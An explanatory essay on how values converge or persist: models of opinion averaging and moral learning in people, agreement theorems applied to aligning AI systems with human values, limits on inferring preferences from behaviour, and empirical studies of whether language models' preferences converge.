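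This interpretation also rewards stubbornness. If Ivan lowered the weight he gives Ruth from 0.4 to 0.05, they would converge on 0.42 instead of 0.7. If they were estimating job losses, Ruth could ask whether his record justified so much confidence in himself, but there is no such record to check when they are averaging ends.

Ruth and Ivan could also agree to use 0.7 for a policy they have to choose together, while each keeps their own values. Bradley distinguishes this kind of consensus, which is based on accepting a procedure, from one in which people change their minds. Values would converge only in the second case.

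Another problem with averaging whole utility functions is that their units are arbitrary. For a wage rise that costs few jobs, the average of Ruth's +10 and Ivan's −5 is +2.5, which favours the rise. If we multiply all of Ivan's utilities by 10, the average falls to −20, though he wants the same things as before. Ruth and Ivan therefore have to agree on how to compare their utilities before averaging them, and no theorem about averaging provides a way to do this.

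### Learning values from people one cares about

In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) model how children might acquire a morality from the people around them. In their model, a person's values are a set of weights on principles about whose welfare counts, such as favouring relatives, favouring one's own group or caring about everyone. A child first uses Bayesian inference to work out other people's weights from their actions, then adopts weights close to those of the people the child values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this second step *external alignment*.

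For each principle, the child picks the weight w that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ aᵢ (w − wᵢ)², over all people i

Here wᵢ is the weight that person i gives the principle, and aᵢ is how much the child currently values that person. The solution is

w = Σ aᵢwᵢ / Σ aᵢ

which is a weighted average, as in DeGroot's model. If a girl values her mother three times as much as a neighbour, and they give favouring relatives weights of 0.6 and 0.2, she will give it 0.5. Evidence tells her what her mother and neighbour value. Her attachment to them, and not any evidence that they are right, is what leads her to value it too.

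Unlike DeGroot's weights, the aᵢ can change as the child learns. If she picks up her mother's loyalty to their group, she will start to value its other members, and then to include their values in her average. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated 20 learners who were each attached to one caregiver. When these attachments were weak, the learners ended up close to the average of their group. When they were strong, each learner mostly copied the caregiver, so the differences between families remained.

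In other simulations, learners also admired a moral exemplar who cared about everyone impartially. Values shifted more when the exemplar influenced 75 per cent of people rather than 25 per cent. The shift lasted into later generations but kept growing only if the exemplar continued to influence people after death, as a saint might through stories. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that a demagogue could use the same process to make people care only about their own group.

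Averaging can't produce values outside the range people already hold, so the model needs another mechanism to explain new ones. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add *internal alignment*, in which people adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular individuals. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who grows attached to Jim, a runaway slave, and comes to give race less weight in deciding whose welfare counts. Hatred of one person can have the opposite effect, so internal alignment doesn't necessarily bring people's values together either.

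### How differences survive

People have been influencing one another for a very long time and still disagree about what matters. Proskurnikov and Tempo trace the question of why to the psychologist Robert Abelson, who developed a continuous-time version of DeGroot's model. Small changes to the averaging rule are enough to explain the persistent disagreement.

In one variant of the model, people stay attached to their original positions. Suppose that in every round Ruth and Ivan give a weight of 0.1 to their original positions and average as before with the remaining 0.9. The gap then shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.09 and stops there. If they give their original positions a weight of 0.5, the gap stops at 0.375.

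People may also listen only to those who already roughly agree with them, an idea called *bounded confidence*, which Hegselmann and Krause used to explain why groups split. In each round, each person moves to the simple average of all the positions within some distance of their own. Suppose six people start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and each listens to anyone within 0.21. At first a chain of influence connects all six. But the people near each end draw their neighbours outwards, and after five rounds the middle two are too far apart to listen to each other. One more round leaves three people at 0.33 and three at 0.67, where they stay. If they had listened to anyone within 0.45, all six would have reached 0.5 in three rounds.

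Differences in values can also survive because parents try to pass on their own. In a model that the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier published in 2001, parents do this because they judge their children's future lives by their own values. A child who doesn't adopt the parents' values copies a random member of society instead. Parents in a minority try harder, because a child who copies a random person will probably pick up the majority's values.

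Suppose 20 per cent of parents are egalitarians and the rest are libertarians. The egalitarians succeed in passing on their values directly 40 per cent of the time, and the libertarians, who can mostly rely on society, only 10 per cent. An egalitarian's child then becomes an egalitarian with a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and a libertarian's child with a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. In the next generation, the share of egalitarians is

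0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.248

so the minority grows. In general, if q is the share of egalitarians, and d_E and d_L are the two groups' rates of direct success, the share changes in each generation by

q(1 − q)(d_E − d_L)

In this example, each group's success rate is half the other group's share of the population, so the population settles at an even split. If egalitarian parents cared twice as much as libertarian parents about passing on their values, and so succeeded twice as often when the groups were the same size, the population would settle at two-thirds egalitarian.

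## Agreement theorems as models of aligning AI with human values

Getting AI systems to act on human values is called the *alignment problem*. A few researchers have treated it as a problem of reaching agreement, and have used theorems that build on Aumann's to work out how much people and AI systems would have to communicate.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) takes this idea furthest. In its model, N agents, some human and some artificial, have to agree about M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective has D possible *task states*. For honesty, a state might describe a question, an AI system's answer and the relevant facts. A function f gives each state a score from 0 to 1, here for the honesty of the answer. The agents don't know which state they are in, and they may have different priors. They take turns announcing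 the score they expect, and learn from each other's announcements as Ruth and Karl did with the nine balls.

They have agreed when, for every objective and every two agents i and k,

|Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε, with a probability above 1 − δ

where Eᵢ[f] is the score that agent i expects, given their own prior and everything they have learned. Nayebi likens the announcements to the ratings that people give to AI systems' answers during training.

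### How much the agents must communicate

Nayebi states a lower bound on this communication. For some objectives and priors, he argues, any method of reaching agreement takes on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

Suppose five agents want to be within ε = 0.01 of each other. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, ten objectives require 10 × 25 × 6.64, or about 1,700 bits, and 1,000 objectives require about 166,000. Greater precision adds much less, since cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the total.

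The proof appears in an earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. Each agent privately receives a large random number, and the score depends on the sum of all the numbers. If one agent sends another only t bits, the chance that their estimates end up within ε of each other is at most 2ε × 2ᵗ. For this chance to reach 1 − δ, t must be at least log₂((1 − δ) / 2ε), which is about 5.5 bits if ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.1. Nayebi then adds up this lower bound over every pair of agents and every objective. The agents have a common prior, so they need to communicate only because of their private information.

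Summing over pairs probably overstates the communication needed, because one message can serve many pairs. With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, and the sum is about 27,000 bits per objective. But 99 agents could each send a rounded version of their number to the hundredth, which could add up the numbers and send everyone the total. This takes about 3,300 bits. In this example, the number of bits grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, N, rather than N². The claim that communication grows with the number of objectives, M, is better supported, because each objective has its own unrelated set of numbers.

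Nayebi also gives an upper bound, which is the number of messages that he argues is always enough:

M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²)

The first term covers building a common prior, and the second covers reaching agreement afterwards. If 50 yes-or-no facts describe a task state, D is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The table again uses five agents, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1.

| Objectives | Lower bound (bits) | Common prior, D = 1,000 (messages) | Common prior, D = 2⁵⁰ (messages) | Agreement afterwards (messages) |
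|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,700 | 250,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 7.8 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000 | 166,000 | 25 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The two bounds are so far apart that they give little indication of how much communication agreement would take in practice. Nayebi narrows the gap for conversations in which each bit can change the odds only by a limited factor and the agents begin by building a common prior. For these he gives a lower bound of M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the priors are, so the communication required grows with D here too.

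### Building a common prior

The nine-ball example shows why building a common prior might take so many messages if Ruth and Karl could have any beliefs at all. Ruth has three cells of three balls. Within each cell, her beliefs fix how likely each ball is relative to the others, which takes two ratios, so she fixes six in total. Karl's cells have four, four and one, so he fixes three ratios in each of the larger cells, which also makes six. But a prior over nine balls has only eight independent ratios, so it usually can't match all twelve.

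Each time a message splits one of the agents' cells, one ratio drops out. After four splits, eight ratios are left, and some prior will always match them if Liang's ant can still reach every ball. In general, N agents need at most about N × D splits, since no agent can have more than D cells. Nayebi argues that as long as the agents disagree, at least one cell splits every N messages or so. Building a common prior therefore takes on the order of N²D messages for each objective. The agents then adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's method, whose length doesn't depend on D.

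But people can disagree without their messages splitting any cells. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a wage rise will cost few jobs, Karl thinks there is a 30 per cent chance, and neither has any private information. Each would announce the same number whatever the truth was, so the announcements rule nothing out. They can repeat 70 and 30 forever, and no common prior will fit both. So the upper bound can't hold for all priors, although Nayebi states it that way. It needs a further assumption, roughly that the agents' private information would resolve the conflict between their priors and that their messages reveal this information. A person and an AI system that have seen the same evidence but weigh it differently don't meet this condition.

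Even when the method works, it requires perfect Bayesian reasoning. Nayebi calculates how many steps two agents with limited computing power would need to imitate such reasoning convincingly, if they already had a common prior and only wanted a 50 per cent chance of being within 0.5 of each other. With his method, the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. There may be much faster methods, but any method that samples possible states will tend to miss rare ones. If a disastrous state has a probability of one in a million, for example, 1,000 samples will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. Nayebi concludes that people should concentrate their oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

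### What the agents have agreed about

For each objective, all the agents use the same function f, so they can expect different scores only if they have different beliefs about the state. Ruth and Ivan's dispute about the minimum wage doesn't fit this model, because they would score a rise differently even if they both knew exactly what it would do.

We could include their dispute by making Ruth's values one objective and Ivan's another. After two studies, everyone might then agree that a rise is worth +9.5 by Ruth's utilities and −5.4 by Ivan's. They would meet Nayebi's criterion for both objectives, but Ruth and Ivan would still vote against each other. Or we could make the correct moral view part of the state, so that f scores how good a rise really is. But everyone would then need evidence about which moral view is correct, and exchanging more messages wouldn't necessarily provide any.

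Nayebi's aim is more modest. In the earlier version of the paper, he explains that the AI system should come to agree with the human about a function that the human "already internally prefers". On this reading, the AI system has no competing aims and is only trying to find out what one person wants. This is a reasonable model of a helpful assistant, but it assumes that the AI system already aims to serve the person's values.

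Nayebi's best-known conclusion is that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable", so people will have to agree on a short list of objectives. His lower bound supports this only if the number of objectives is astronomically large. The bound for 1,000 objectives is 166,000 bits, which would fit in a 21-kilobyte file. If every combination of 50 yes-or-no circumstances needed its own objective, the total would be about 23 million gigabytes. But the bound describes a worst case in which learning about one objective reveals nothing about the others. Human values are probably related, since someone who knows how much a person cares about poverty can guess many of that person's other opinions. A short list may still be a good idea, but the bound can't be used to decide whose values should be on it.

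### Agreement without a common prior

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) showed how two parties can reach agreement without a common prior or perfect Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a doctor and an AI system see one patient a day and forecast whether a treatment will work. They know different things about the patient, and take turns giving probabilities until their forecasts are within ε of each other. They then learn whether the treatment worked.

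Instead of sharing a prior, both have to be *calibrated* in a particular way. Take all the days on which the doctor gives 40 per cent and the AI system replies with 70. The treatment should work on 70 per cent of those days. If both forecasters always meet this standard, then over a long enough period they will agree on at least a fraction 1 − δ of days within

1 / (δε²)

announcements. This is the same limit that Aaronson proved for Bayesians with a common prior.

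This is because every disagreement makes the forecasts more accurate. On the days in the example, the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.30 for the doctor's forecast and 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for the AI system's reply. The improvement, 0.09, is the square of the gap between 0.4 and 0.7. Since the error can't fall below zero, large gaps can't continue for long. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that can turn any forecasting model into one that converses in this way.

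The daily outcomes lead Ruth and Ivan to agree, whereas agreement in Aumann's theorem depends on a common prior. If they argued every day about whether governments should set wages, they would see no outcome in the evening that settled who had been right. An AI system could learn to predict what each of them would say about a policy, since it could check those predictions, but this would not bring their opinions closer together.

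Collina and colleagues also consider a version in which the doctor and the AI system suggest treatments instead of giving probabilities. They agree even faster, within 1/(δε) suggestions. But Collina and colleagues assume that both choose the treatment that is best according to the doctor's utility function, which the AI system knows from the start.

Reaching agreement quickly doesn't guarantee a good decision. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) study two agents with different information and the same goal in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*. They construct cases in which ten well-chosen bits would be enough for a perfect decision, but the agents immediately agree on an action with an expected utility of at most 1/32, out of a maximum of 1. If the agents keep talking until their decision will never change, they are sure to do at least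 that well, but this can take longer than telling each other everything they observed.

Bedaywi and colleagues therefore look directly for short, useful conversations, whether or not they resemble Aumann's. They give an algorithm that finds one in a reasonable time whenever a short one exists. The conversation it finds may use exponentially more bits than the minimum, but the number of bits doesn't depend on how many things the agents might have observed. Their approach requires weaker assumptions about the agents' information than earlier work did, but the agents must still have the same utility function and know how their observations are related.

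Another approach lets the AI systems have different values and makes them compete. *Emergent Alignment via Competition (2025)* shows that a user can sometimes do about as well with several misaligned AI systems as with one perfectly aligned system. The main condition is that the user's utility function is close to some weighted average of theirs. For example, suppose one AI system has Mina's utilities for a wage rise, +10 if few jobs are lost and −40 if many are, and another has +10 and +20. The average is +10 and −10, which matches Ruth's utilities. No weighted average could match Ivan's, because he gives a rise −5 even if few jobs are lost, and both systems give that outcome +10. If the method works, Ruth gets good advice without anyone's values changing.

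### Inferring values from behaviour

The doctor's AI system was given the doctor's utility function, but usually an AI system would have to work out what people want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) showed that people's behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what they want.

They describe a person as a combination of a *reward function* R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Suppose an AI system has watched Ruth campaign for a higher minimum wage, and can already predict everything she will ever do. It could explain her behaviour in several ways:

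- She wants low-paid workers to be better off, and usually acts sensibly.
- She wants them to be worse off, and always chooses the actions that serve her aims worst.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions that she does perform, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants nothing, and would act this way whatever she wanted.

These explanations make identical predictions in every situation, so they are unidentified hypotheses, like hypotheses about the intentions of the person who bent the coin. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that any reward function can be paired with a planner that would produce Ruth's behaviour.

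Choosing the simplest explanation, as people often do in science, doesn't work here. The second explanation is almost exactly as simple as the first, because it just reverses both the reward and the planner. The last two need little more than a description of what Ruth does, so they are close to the simplest explanations possible. A realistic account has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each one is. Mindermann and Armstrong argue, though they can't prove it, that this makes the realistic account more complicated than the absurd ones.

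They conclude that an AI system needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, which it can't learn from behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

More data can't get around this result, so today's training methods add assumptions instead. When developers train a model on people's ratings, they assume people tend to give higher ratings to the answers they really want. A language model may also pick up many of our shared assumptions from text in which people explain each other's motives. These assumptions probably rule out the idea that Ruth secretly wants workers to suffer, but they help less when people disagree about whether a choice was a mistake, such as giving up a safe career for a risky one. Nayebi suggests that AI systems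 could treat preferences as hidden variables and infer them from what people do and say, but any such inference would depend on assumptions like these.

### Whether language models come to want the same things

Language models from different companies might also converge with each other, even if nobody intends it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models by repeatedly asking them which of two outcomes they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They fitted a utility function to each model's answers and found that the more capable the models were, the more similar their utility functions were.

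Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this happens because companies train large models on much of the same text, but didn't test this explanation. Their evidence consists of models' answers to hypothetical questions, and the preferences in those answers might not match how the models act.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the choices more consequential by requiring each model to start on the task it chose. They gave pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten companies. In one experiment, the models chose between questions to answer. Most preferred explaining concepts over giving ethical judgements or recommending products, and the typical correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79. In another, they chose between pieces of professional work. The correlations were then only about 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models showed almost no agreement. Strong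 models tended to agree with other strong models, and weak models with weak ones. This fits the idea that preferences change with capability, but it isn't the steady convergence that Mazeika and colleagues reported.

The models were also more alike in what they wrote than in what they did. Wang and colleagues let them write about anything, and 84 per cent of the essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. Given a computer and free time, some models drew fractals and others read astronomy news.

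Other studies disagree about how similar the models are. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 3,000 realistic dilemmas and found correlations of at least 0.99 between the values expressed in any two models' decisions. The 47 people tested varied widely, but their average was very close to the models'. So the models resembled the average person more than people resembled one another. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam and colleagues, 2025) found significant differences among six older models on 27 of 30 everyday tasks. These results may be compatible, because two models can answer individual questions differently and still have similar priorities on average.

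Even a single model's preferences depend on what it is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad priorities stayed much the same, but their rankings of similar outcomes often changed. Their exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region they treated as equal to one life in another, typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5. Two models that agree when asked a question on its own may therefore disagree when the same choice arises during a task.

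None of these studies establishes why the models are alike. Shared training text is a plausible cause, but companies also train their models to be helpful and harmless in similar ways. Wang and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes because they had no access to models that hadn't yet had this further training. Comparing models before and after it would help, as would training otherwise identical models on different text.

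If shared text is the explanation, the models have converged much as children do when they copy the same caregiver. Text records what people value, and a model can learn this whether or not those things are worth valuing. Models trained on the writings of a different culture would probably agree just as closely, but on different values.
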